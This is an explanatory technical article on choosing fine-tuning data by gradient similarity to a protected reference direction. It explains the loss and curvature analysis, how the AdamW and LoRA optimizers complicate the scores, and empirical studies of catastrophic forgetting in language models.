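# Choosing fine-tuning data by gradient similarity to a protected direction: how the scores work and what they preserve

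## Fine-tuning, gradients and forgetting

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to adapt a model to a narrower purpose, such as answering medical questions or operating software tools. In the usual form, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers from another source. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Retention is how much of its earlier performance the model keeps.

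Data selection means choosing which of the available examples to train on. People often do it to save computing time or drop poor examples, but they can also do it to preserve abilities the model already has. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, Orthogonal Gradient Selection, in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*. It starts from a reference set of a few hundred examples of the general abilities to protect. An example's gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would raise the error on that example fastest, and the average gradient over the reference set is the reference direction. The method compares the gradient of each candidate training example with the reference direction and favours candidates whose gradients do not oppose it. The idea is that a small training step on such a candidate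 should leave performance on the general examples roughly unchanged or improve it.

### Loss, gradient and step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss on a training example measures how badly it predicted the answer. To compute the loss, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token of the answer, then add up the results. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6, and one assigned 1 adds nothing.

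The loss depends on the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, written together as θ. The per-example gradient g is a vector with one entry for each parameter, and the entry is the change in that example's loss per unit change in the parameter. Because g points uphill, towards higher loss, a step of gradient descent goes the other way:

θ′ = θ − ηg

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. In practice, training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step.

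The inner product of two gradients measures whether they agree or conflict. It is calculated by multiplying each entry of one vector by the matching entry of the other and adding up the results. Dividing the inner product by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (orthogonal, or at a right angle) to 1 (same direction).

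If a model has only two parameters, its gradients can be drawn as arrows on paper. Let the reference direction be (4, 3), an arrow of length 5 that points right and somewhat up.

- A candidate gradient of (3, 4) lies close to it. The inner product is 12 + 12 = 24 and the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.
- A gradient of (−3, 4) stands at a right angle to it, since −12 + 12 = 0.
- A gradient of (−5, 0) points left. The inner product is −20 and the cosine similarity −0.8.

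Training steps move against the gradient, so a step on the last candidate moves the model to the right. That direction is partly uphill for the reference examples, so their loss rises. A short step on the (−3, 4) candidate leaves their loss roughly unchanged. Cosine similarity ignores the gradient's length, so (−0.05, 0) scores the same as (−5, 0), even though a step on it does a hundredth of the harm.

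### LoRA and AdamW

Many fine-tuning runs leave the model's original parameters unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced, freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. Only B and A change during training. A 4,096 by 4,096 W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together hold 65,536. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Under LoRA, a per-example gradient needs entries only for B and A, so it is far shorter, takes less memory to store and needs less computation to compare.

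The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and it is rarely the plain rule above. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its recent gradient entries and one of their squares. The parameter's step is the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying every gradient by a constant therefore doesn't change the step, and each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate at most. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, a variant that also shrinks all parameters by the same small fraction at every step. AdamW applies this shrinking, called weight decay, separately from the gradient rescaling.

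Adam rescales each parameter separately, which changes the direction of the step as well as its length. Suppose the gradient were (−3, 4) at every step. Adam's ratio would settle at (−1, 1), whose inner product with the reference direction (4, 3) is −1, compared with 0 for the raw gradient. Training on a candidate whose raw gradient is orthogonal to the reference direction would then raise the reference loss slightly.

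### How researchers measure forgetting

The most common way to measure forgetting is to compare a model's scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, before and after fine-tuning. Work on gradient-based selection repeatedly uses three benchmarks. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems. MMLU tests knowledge with 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, by the count in *Industrial-Instruction* (2026). ARC-Challenge consists of science questions. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) calculate a single figure for retention by averaging the fine-tuned model's accuracy over nine categories of earlier ability, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, and subtracting the original model's average.

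An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another may score the same as before. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that the gain does not make up for the loss, so they count the individual questions that flip from right to wrong. They then subtract an estimate of the flips that happen by chance, since a model that does not know an answer may guess correctly the first time and wrongly the second.

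If a model scores 80 percent on a four-option test both before and after training, the benchmark shows no forgetting, even if 10 percent of the questions flip from right to wrong and another 10 percent from wrong to right. By the formula of Harmon and colleagues, about 6.7 percent of the original answers were lucky guesses, and luck explains 1.3 of the 10 points lost, which leaves 8.7 points of forgetting. The formula treats guessing before and after training as independent. If the model instead guesses on the same questions both times, luck would explain 5 points, so the correction may well be too small.

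The third measure, the loss on old data, is the closest to the gradient argument. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines forgetting as the rise in loss on held-out examples of the earlier tasks. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) applies a similar measure to small models, using held-out text from their original training data. With the fine-tuning loss held equal, the rise was usually largest after fine-tuning on code or mathematics and smallest after fine-tuning on music. A newer family of optimizers based on Muon caused 1.6 to 2.1 times as much forgetting as AdamW. Outside researchers can seldom measure forgetting this way in large models, because developers keep much of the original training data private. They have to use stand-ins, such as a reference set.

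### How much models forget

Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They tested it on new questions about those authors and on four general benchmarks: MMLU, IFEval (following formatting instructions) and two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The original model scored 53.5 percent on the author questions. The other columns give changes in percentage points.

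| Training | Author questions | MMLU | IFEval | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 83.5% | −19.6 | −9.4 | −7.3 | −2.0 | −9.6 |
| All parameters, small learning rate | 65.8% | −3.2 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −2.2 | −1.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −9.2 | −9.1 | −4.4 | −6.9 | −7.4 |

Full fine-tuning raised the score on the new task by 30 points but lowered the general knowledge score by almost 20. LoRA halved the drop on MMLU but did worse than full fine-tuning on WinoGrande, and its average was only a little better.

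Results elsewhere vary widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models, most of them popular public ones, with the models they came from. The fine-tuned models scored 33.2 points lower on general ability on average. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports much smaller drops for a Qwen3-8B model that learned a specialist programming language through a variant of LoRA. Its MMLU score fell from 76.5 to 73.9 percent, and its score on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 92.0 to 90.5 percent.

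Part of the spread comes from how aggressively people train the model. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a model for software tool use, trying many combinations of learning rate and batch size. One combination scored 1.03 points lower on tool use than the best one but retained 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. Picking the run with the best new-task score, as Prashant and colleagues did for their comparison methods, can therefore mean accepting forgetting that gentler training would have avoided.

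However, gentler training is not always enough. In the table above, the small learning rate lost most of the gain on the author questions. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem with bar exam questions, where their best compromise for supervised fine-tuning still reduced earlier ability by 9.9 points. Forgetting seems to come partly from careless settings and partly from the task itself, so a selection method has to be compared with a well-tuned run before it can be credited with improving retention.

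### Suppressed or lost

A lower score may mean that the model has lost an ability, or only that it has stopped showing it. One of Tang and colleagues' nutrition models replies to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate figure. Their three nutrition models recognised non-food requests 22.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 98.8 percent for the original models. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of general language understanding, but a strong new tendency to answer in one format could produce the same score.

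In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate the two possibilities with an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in several equivalent ways. They trained small models on the whole grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of the rules (three of the six for each symbol in the main experiment). The models soon almost stopped producing the deleted rules, which had made up half of their output. But they still internally represented deleted and retained expansions as equivalent, and when a deleted rule appeared in the input, they could still use it to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

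Halving the learning rate doubles the time until the behaviour disappears and quadruples the time until the representation does. This would be expected if a steady push from the average gradient suppresses the behaviour, while random variation between batches slowly accumulates and erodes the representation. Removing the steady push after the behaviour had disappeared did not change the representation's slow decay, which supports this explanation.

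Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model of English and French text that they then trained on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. Training on French examples restored its French at once if done before the deterioration, but relearning was much harder afterwards. In two code-writing models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the delay between the loss of output and the loss of representations appeared only in limited cases, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to large models.

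The distinction between suppressed and lost knowledge matters for selection by gradient direction in two ways. First, the reference loss rises as soon as a model stops producing the old answers, even if the knowledge behind them is intact and a little retraining would restore the answers. Second, if knowledge is actually lost through accumulated noise with no consistent direction, a rule that compares each candidate with one average gradient is better suited to preventing suppression than to preventing this slow decay.

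## Why an orthogonal update should leave other behaviour unchanged, and when it does not

Choosing training examples by gradient direction relies on predicting how one step on a candidate will change the general loss, which is the average loss on the reference set. The prediction comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. The argument for orthogonal updates uses only the slope. It holds for a short enough step, but fine-tuning takes many steps, and they may not be short enough.

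### The change in general loss after one step

Let g₀ be the reference direction, which is the gradient of the general loss. If the parameters move by a small vector Δ, the general loss changes by approximately

g₀ · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The inner product g₀ · Δ is the slope term, and ½ ΔᵀHΔ is the curvature term. The Hessian H is a table with one row and one column for every parameter. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one parameter changes. ΔᵀHΔ is a single number that is large when the loss bends sharply upwards along Δ. The approximation leaves out terms in the third and higher powers of Δ, which hardly matter when Δ is short.

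A plain gradient step on a candidate with gradient g moves the parameters by −ηg. Substituting this for Δ gives

change in general loss ≈ −η(g₀ · g) + ½η²(gᵀHg)

A first-order prediction keeps only the slope term. Halving the learning rate η halves the slope term but divides the curvature term by four, so the slope term dominates once the step is short enough, unless it is exactly zero. Its sign depends on the angle between the two gradients. Take the earlier reference direction of (4, 3) and a learning rate of 0.01:

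- **Opposed:** the candidate (−5, 0) has an inner product of −20 with the reference direction, so the general loss rises by 0.2.
- **Orthogonal:** the candidate (−3, 4) has an inner product of 0, so the general loss stays the same.
- **Aligned:** the candidate (3, 4) has an inner product of 24, so the general loss falls by 0.24.

By this calculation, an orthogonal candidate is harmless and an aligned one helps retention. The calculation also justifies scoring candidates one at a time. The slope term for a batch is the average of the slope terms for its examples, so a batch of harmless examples is harmless to first order. Curvature terms do not average this way, because they grow with the square of the distance moved. If the slope term is zero, ten steps along the same gradient do about a hundred times as much damage as one.

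Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that gives the change in loss as the slope term plus a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as η². They define a "safety subspace" of gradients whose inner product with the reference direction is zero or positive, and write that a model can train freely on nearly orthogonal examples without risking forgetting. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because it does not give the size of the remainder at the learning rates people use. It also applies only to the average loss over the reference examples, so an orthogonal step can still raise the loss on some of them while lowering it on others.

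### Curvature can outweigh the slope

A loss with two parameters shows how large the remainder can be. Let the general loss be ½(x² + 100y²), a long valley with steep sides. Its gradient is (x, 100y). At (1, 0), the loss is 0.5 and the reference direction is (1, 0).

A candidate with gradient (0, 1) is orthogonal to the gradient of the general loss. A step of size 0.1 moves the model to (1, −0.1), where the general loss is ½(1 + 1) = 1.0, double its previous value. The slope term is zero, so the whole increase comes from the curvature term, ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5.

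Here are three candidates after the same step of 0.1 from the same point:

| Candidate gradient | Cosine with reference direction | General loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.605 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.000 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.905 |

The directly opposed candidate raises the loss least. The candidate (1, 1) is well aligned with the reference direction, but it still raises the loss because its step also climbs the steep side of the valley. At a learning rate of 0.001, the candidates rank as the first-order argument predicts: the opposed candidate raises the loss by about 0.001, the orthogonal one raises it by 0.00005, and the aligned one lowers it. The opposed and orthogonal candidates switch order at a learning rate of about 0.02. Whether cosine similarity ranks candidates correctly therefore depends on the step length and how uneven the curvature is, neither of which it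 measures.

### Abilities the model has already learned well

The slope in the valley example was substantial, but for an ability that a model has learned thoroughly, it may be close to zero in every direction. Training lowers the loss until it reaches a minimum, where the gradient is zero. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proves that, from an exact minimum of the old loss, all forgetting comes from curvature and higher-order terms.

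A lot of earlier work on forgetting started from this assumption. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. It multiplies the squared distance each weight has moved by an estimate of that weight's importance, sums the results over all weights, and adds the total to the new task's loss as a penalty. This penalty is a simplified curvature term. In the valley example, a penalty based on the true curvature would weight movement in y a hundred times as heavily as movement in x.

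Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, dropped the slope term explicitly. They assumed that training on the first task had converged, which gave them a bound:

forgetting ≤ ½ λ ‖Δ‖²

Here λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δ‖ is the distance the parameters move during the second task. The orthogonal step in the valley example reaches this bound, ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, because it happens to run along the direction of largest curvature.

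If the bound reflects what happens in practice, training the first task into a flatter region should reduce later forgetting. Mirzadeh and colleagues flattened the loss around the solution for a digit-recognition task by using settings such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a decaying learning rate. Using these settings on the first task alone cut the forgetting score from 19.4 to 4.8, and using them on both tasks cut it to 1.6. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) later found the same correlation between curvature and forgetting across different model scales and training regimes.

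Gradient selection keeps only the slope term, whereas elastic weight consolidation keeps only the curvature term. *PLATE* (2026) favours the curvature term for well-trained models. It also proves that approximate orthogonality alone can leave some forgetting in the worst case, and it recommends avoiding high-curvature directions, which some projection methods also do.

#### Evidence from language models

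Evidence from language models also points to curvature. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained some small models with an optimizer that favours flat regions and others with AdamW, then fine-tuned both kinds on code. At equal fine-tuning loss, the loss on the original data rose by 0.1 for a 60-million-parameter model from the flat region and by 0.5 for the matching AdamW model. In a one-billion-parameter model, using the flatness-favouring optimizer only in a late phase of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31 percent after fine-tuning on mathematics, but did not help after fine-tuning on music. These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because they change the curvature and observe the effect. However, Watts and colleagues assume that the slope term is small after long pretraining, and they don't measure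 how much it contributes to the forgetting.

Kwapong measured both terms in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026), using small image classifiers that learned one task and then another by plain gradient descent. Three of the four setups learned the old task well. In the fourth, a small convolutional network reached only 78 percent accuracy and didn't improve with longer training. The table shows the results when each task had its own outputs and forgetting was slow.

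| | Old task well learned (three setups) | Old task half learned |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a task trained alone | 97–99% | 78% |
| Length of old task's gradient relative to the new task's | 4–7% | 94% |
| Slope term's share of the two terms | 25–35% | 57% |
| Rank correlation of slope term with forgetting | −0.29 to 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation of curvature term with forgetting | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.17 |

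For the well-learned tasks, the slope term made up a quarter to a third of the measured total but did not help predict which pairs of tasks would cause the most forgetting, while for the half-learned task it was the better predictor. When the tasks shared outputs and forgetting was fast, the slope term's share fell to 10–12 percent for the well-learned tasks and 23 percent for the half-learned one. The networks are tiny compared with language models, and slow forgetting lowered accuracy on the well-learned tasks by only about one point on average. But the pattern matches the mathematics and suggests that a reference direction is most informative about abilities the model has only partly acquired.

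Kwapong's measurements are also evidence against relying on high dimensionality to keep other behaviour unchanged. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that, with many parameters, a random movement will mostly miss the few directions of high curvature, so their bound should usually be loose. But a new task's gradient isn't random. Multiplying a vector by the Hessian stretches its components along high-curvature directions, which would usually turn a random vector through a large angle. In the well-learned setups, the cosine between the new task's gradient and its product with the Hessian was 0.59 to 0.62.

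#### Small gradients in WeAct

In *WeAct*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained one LoRA adapter for the open model Qwen3-32B on three skills in turn: planning research, searching for evidence and writing up the answer. Earlier skills deteriorated as the adapter learned later ones. Yet when they trained a single adapter on all three skills together, the skills' gradients mostly had positive cosine similarities, so to first order a step on one skill should not have hurt another. They explain the forgetting by proposing that a skill's gradients become small once the model has fitted it. Further training can then damage the skill through curvature and other higher-order effects, even if no gradients conflict.

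The explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. The cosines come from joint training, whereas the forgetting occurred in sequential training. Writing had the smallest gradients for most of the joint run, and in the larger of the two sequential adapters it lost 49 percent of what it had gained, compared with 25 percent for searching and 13 percent for planning. But writing lost the fewest points of accuracy, 1.5 compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the other two. Its percentage is high mainly because it had gained only about 3 points.

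#### Noise in a small reference direction

The direction of a small gradient is also hard to estimate. Suppose individual reference gradients scatter around their true average by a typical distance σ. Averaging 400 of them leaves an error of about σ/20. If the true average is also σ/20 long, the estimated direction will have a cosine of about 0.7 with the true one. If the true average is only σ/100 long, the cosine falls to about 0.2, and candidate scores mostly reflect which examples happened to be in the reference set. Cosine similarity divides out the length of the reference direction, so this problem is not visible in the scores.

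In practice, a language model's reference gradient may be far from zero, because the model did not converge on the few hundred test-style examples used to compute it. A model can reliably solve an arithmetic problem and still assign a low probability to the exact wording of a human-written solution. The resulting gradient would be large and stable, but it would partly reflect how to imitate that wording. Protecting this direction could preserve the style of the reference answers more than the ability to reach them.

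### Gradients change over many steps

The analysis so far has been local. *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses a local view to exclude the effects of data order, optimizer state, learning-rate schedules and higher-order drift, all of which are present in a real training run.

In the valley example, a single step makes a score obsolete. After the step to (1, −0.1), the reference gradient is (1, −10). The cosine for the candidate (0, 1) has changed from exactly 0 to −0.995, so another step on it would go almost directly up the gradient of the general loss. In general, a movement Δ changes the reference gradient from g₀ to approximately g₀ + HΔ, so the curvature that damages the general loss within a step also makes the scores wrong for the next step.

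Frequent re-scoring would address both problems. If a method took very short steps and recomputed both gradients before each one, the slope terms would add up to the true change in general loss. That would take a lot of computation, and Zhang and colleagues instead compute the reference direction once and use it throughout selection.

Kwapong's results suggest that this drift matters. One good predictor of slow forgetting was the rate at which a step on the new task changed the old task's gradient, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 for well-learned tasks. Kwapong also tried to predict forgetting from a summary of the weights, the gradient and the 20 directions of greatest curvature, stored when the old task ended. This predictor did about as well as one that used the old data when forgetting was slow, but when forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved far from those in the summary,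 and the predictor fell well behind on two of three datasets. Storing 100 curvature directions instead of 20 barely helped, so the summary seems to have failed because it was out of date.

A local prediction that uses only the slope term may miss damage, but adding the curvature term doesn't make it accurate over a whole run. Watts and colleagues compared the loss after fine-tuning with a prediction from the curvature term alone. The prediction was close at small fine-tuning learning rates but increasingly overestimated the damage at larger ones.

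### A test over whole fine-tuning runs

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how far first-order predictions hold in language models. They used LoRA to train six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the main version of the experiment, a model first learned 320 invented associations, 64 of which they chose to protect, and then trained on 128 new ones. In another version, they protected 64 true facts that the model already knew while training it on false statements about other subjects.

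The second round of training used plain gradient descent on small batches and usually lasted 40 steps. Su and Zhang capped the length of each gradient at 1. For every protected fact, they tracked the margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable of three alternatives. They checked the margins every ten steps and counted a fact as forgotten if its margin fell below zero at any check.

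The first-order model comes from a reference training run and replays of that run with small nudges to the parameters along eight directions derived from the gradients of the margins. Each replay used the same batches in the same order, so any difference in a margin came from the nudge. The change in margin per unit of nudge is a response coefficient. The model captures more than a cosine between two gradients at the start, because each coefficient includes the effects of all the training between the nudge and the later measurement.

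#### Accurate for small changes, wrong about forgetting

For new combinations of small nudges along gradient directions, first-order predictions of the change in margin had a correlation of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured changes across the six models. With random directions, the correlation was only 0.057, because the effects were smaller than the numerical noise in the model's calculations.

Su and Zhang then used the model to make five predictions about forgetting and preregistered a success criterion for each, but all five predictions failed on new data.

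| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The probability of forgetting each fact | Average error of 0.060, above the limit of 0.05; every error was a false alarm |
| Rotating random noise added to the parameters changes the forgetting rate by 0.145 | Change of 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.043 to 0.105 |
| Facts whose coefficients drift more have larger prediction errors | Rank correlation fell from 0.639 to 0.075 on new facts |
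| Two training histories that reach the same margins have the same distribution of futures | The futures differed (p = 0.00035) |
| Two gradient directions predict how runs diverge | They predicted how much the runs diverged but not which way |

The first prediction failed narrowly. The second is the most relevant to data selection because it tests whether the direction of movement matters as much as a first-order model implies when the amount of movement is fixed. The measured effect was less than a quarter of the predicted one and may have been zero. But the experiment rotated random noise rather than selecting training examples, so the result is only indirect evidence against selection by direction.

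Su and Zhang attribute the failures mainly to distance. In Qwen3-0.6B, they had checked the first-order model for parameter changes up to a length of 0.080, where its relative error was already 0.37. The median fact had a margin of 0.71 and a response of 0.50 per unit of movement, so forgetting it would take a movement of about 1.4, roughly 18 times the largest change they had checked. They also prove that measurements inside a region cannot determine what happens outside it, because two systems can match perfectly within the region and still give very different probabilities of forgetting.

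The figure of 18 is for a typical fact and assumes that the linear model holds. Because the gradient length is capped at 1, no step can be longer than the learning rate, so a 40-step run at the highest listed rate, 0.03, can move the parameters by at most 1.2. The facts that the model forgot in such runs must have had smaller margins than the typical fact, stronger responses, or responses that grew during training.

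#### When the first-order model could be trusted

Su and Zhang next looked for an upper limit on the probability that the model forgets a given fact, which is less than a forecast. Whether the limit applies depends on two quantities, and they can compute both before the runs they want to predict.

- **The margin distance a** is the lowest margin the fact reaches in the reference run, minus a small buffer of 0.01.
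- **The coefficient-change term R** is the most by which changes in the response coefficients could shift the margin. It adds up the differences between the coefficients at an intermediate check and those at the end of the run, multiplied by the largest possible random part of each step.

The random choice of batches pushes the margin up and down during training. A standard result about sums of random shocks, Freedman's inequality, limits the probability that these pushes ever carry the margin across the boundary:

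probability ≤ exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3)))

V is the estimated variance of the accumulated pushes, and c is the largest possible single push. The formula requires R to be smaller than a. Su and Zhang certify a fact as safe if the result is below 0.05. They also tried a simplified bound that sets R to zero and so treats the coefficients as fixed.

For example, a fact might have a = 0.5, V = 0.01 and c = 0.02. If R is 0.2, the complete bound is about 0.024, which is enough to certify the fact, and the simplified bound is about 0.0001. If R is 0.6, the complete bound no longer applies, because the changing coefficients alone could use up the margin, but the simplified bound is still about 0.0001.

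They tested the bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, mostly with 32 fresh training runs per condition. The results cover only facts the model retained in the reference run. The simplified bound certified 81 percent of these but failed in 14 conditions, where the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed. This happened for 34 facts, all of which had R ≥ a. For these facts, the margins varied across runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount, compared with 1.6 times for facts with R < a.

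The complete bound held in all 112 conditions but certified only 24 percent of facts. A simpler test is whether R is below a, which was true of about 31 percent of facts. The models never forgot a fact that passed this test in 44,976 pairs of one fact and one training run. When R was above a, the risk of forgetting rose with the ratio of R to a, and when R was at least 16 times a, the models forgot 63 percent of facts in at least one run.

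Large margins explain only part of why facts with R below a were not forgotten. A rule that used only the margin, with a threshold of 0.66, classed about 18,200 fact-runs as safe, but five of them were forgotten. The rule that R must be below a classed more than twice as many as safe, and none of those were forgotten.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Su and Zhang noticed the pattern only after seeing part of the data. They then registered two confirmatory studies with 43 conditions in total, and the complete bound held in all of them. The simplified bound failed on three facts, too few to say much about where failures occur. The test within a single condition is also weak, since a fact with a limit of 0.05 had to be forgotten in at least 8 of 32 runs to count as a failure. The formal guarantee covers a linear approximation of the margin, so its success on the actual models is an empirical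 finding.

This result gives mixed support to selection by gradient direction. First-order information identified in advance a group of facts that were safe over a whole run. But this required replaying the run repeatedly, typically using as much compute as 38 full training runs, and for most facts the response coefficients changed too much for a guarantee. Most of the facts without a guarantee also survived, so losing the first-order guarantee does not mean a fact will be forgotten. Su and Zhang left the training data unchanged, so they did not test whether choosing different examples would have protected more facts. A later section covers whether gradient scores predict which examples a model forgets in practice.

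### AdamW does not step along the raw gradient

Su and Zhang's main results are for plain gradient descent, whereas much fine-tuning uses AdamW. As the previous section explained, Adam rescales each parameter's step separately. If D is a table with these scaling factors on its diagonal, and momentum is ignored, the slope term becomes

−η(g₀ᵀDg)

A candidate is harmless to first order when this weighted product is zero, not when g₀ · g = 0. The orthogonal candidate in the earlier example was slightly harmful for this reason. The unweighted product can also make a helpful candidate look harmful. A steady gradient of (4, −6) has an inner product of −2 with the reference direction (4, 3), but Adam turns it into (1, −1), which has an inner product of +1 and lowers the general loss.

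Momentum further complicates the scores. Adam steps along a running average of recent gradients, so the step taken on one example depends partly on the examples before it. Shi and colleagues qualify their first-order formula in the same way, noting that an adaptive optimizer's update also depends on the optimizer's state. Weight decay adds a change that does not depend on the candidate's gradient. Under LoRA, it shrinks the added matrices, which pulls the model back towards its original behaviour and may slightly help retention.

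Adam can also make the curvature term larger. Under plain gradient descent, small gradients produce short steps, which keep that term small. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradients, so each parameter can move by about the learning rate even when all the gradients are tiny. With 10 million trainable parameters and a learning rate of 0.0001, a single step can be about 0.32 long. Su and Zhang's longest step under plain gradient descent was 0.03, and the curvature term grows with the square of the step length.

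Su and Zhang tested their first-order model under plain gradient descent and under Adam. With plain gradient descent, doubling a nudge multiplied its effect by 1.92 to 2.06 over the full run, close to the factor of 2 that the model predicts. With Adam, this scaling held for only about ten steps. If candidate scores go out of date as quickly, a method that uses Adam would have to recompute them every few steps, which would cancel much of the saving from scoring the data in advance.

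## Computing the reference direction

Every candidate's score depends on the reference direction. Computing it takes four steps: pick examples of the abilities to keep, compute the gradient of each, average the gradients, and store the result in a form that can be compared with the candidates' gradients. The examples and the averaging determine what the method can protect, while how it computes and stores gradients mostly determines how much compute and storage it needs.

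### The reference set

Zhang and colleagues use 400 examples: 150 problems from the training portion of GSM8K, 150 questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set, and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca-GPT4, with answers written by GPT-4. They use the same set whether the new domain is medicine, law or finance. Sampling from training data keeps the test questions out of the reference set, but GSM8K and MMLU are also two of the three benchmarks they use to measure retention, so their results mostly concern abilities that the reference set covers.

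A small reference set is probably enough. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests while removing the part of each update that lay along reference gradients (see the section on projection). They estimated each reference gradient from 50, 100, 150 or 200 examples. After supervised fine-tuning, the MMLU score was 71.7 percent with 50 examples and 73.2 percent with 150, and using 200 did not raise it further.

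### From examples to one vector

Backpropagation works back through the model's layers to find the gradient for each reference example, and the reference direction is the plain average:

g₀ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The reference direction can be computed with a running total, so the 400 gradients don't all have to be kept in memory. Zhang and colleagues compute g₀ on a small proxy model.

With LoRA, the point in training at which the direction is computed affects which of its entries are non-zero. If G is the gradient for a full weight matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. B starts at zero, so A's gradient is also zero at the start, and a direction computed then has non-zero entries only for B. Those entries depend on the random starting values of A, so the reference and candidate gradients must use the same A.

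In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem, choosing data that improves a target task, and found that gradients from an untuned model were poor guides. They first trained Llama-2-7B on a random 5 percent of the data and computed gradients at four points during that training. Data selected with these gradients gave an average score of 49.3 percent on three benchmarks. Data selected with gradients from the untuned model gave 46.2 percent, barely above the 46.0 percent for random selection. However, the untuned model had no optimizer state, so this comparison also replaced Adam's rescaled updates with raw gradients.

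A plain average gives more weight to gradients with larger norms. Xia and colleagues found that when the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, shorter answers tend to produce larger gradients. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, whereas a GSM8K solution takes several sentences. Suppose the three groups of reference examples have gradients at right angles to each other, with a norm of 10 for MMLU and 2 for the others. The reference direction would then have a cosine of 0.97 with the MMLU gradients, 0.19 with GSM8K and 0.13 with Alpaca-GPT4. If all the gradients had the same norm, the cosines would be 0.64, 0.64 and 0.43. If the loss is summed over tokens, longer answers may produce larger gradients instead.

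Scaling every gradient to length 1 before averaging would restore the intended mix, but the result would no longer be the gradient of the average loss. Zhang and colleagues' formula does not include this step.

### Choosing the most opposed examples

Zhang and colleagues also describe an optional rule for choosing the reference set. It picks the set of k examples, from a larger pool of general examples, whose average gradient has the lowest cosine similarity to the average gradient of the domain data. The aim is to protect the knowledge that training on the domain is most likely to damage.

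There are far too many possible sets of general examples to check them all. Ranking the examples one by one is faster but can lead to a different choice. For example, let the domain average be (1, 0). The general gradients (−1, 2) and (−1, −2) each have a cosine of only −0.45 with it, but their second components cancel, so their average is (−1, 0), which is directly opposed to the domain average. Two copies of (−2, 1) have a cosine of −0.89 each, and so does their average. Under the rule, the first pair ranks higher, although ranking the examples individually would favor the second.

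The rule also makes the domain data look more harmful. The candidates' average inner product with the reference direction equals the inner product of the two sets' average gradients, and the rule favours reference sets that make this negative. A score threshold that works with a random reference set could therefore reject many more candidates with this rule. Zhang and colleagues' ablation experiments, which remove one part of the method at a time, do not test the rule.

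### What the average hides

Suppose the reference set has two examples, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0). A candidate with gradient (0, 1) is orthogonal to this average, so its orthogonality score is 1, the maximum. But a gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the candidate changes the loss on both reference examples. To first order, it lowers the first loss by 0.1 and raises the second by the same amount.

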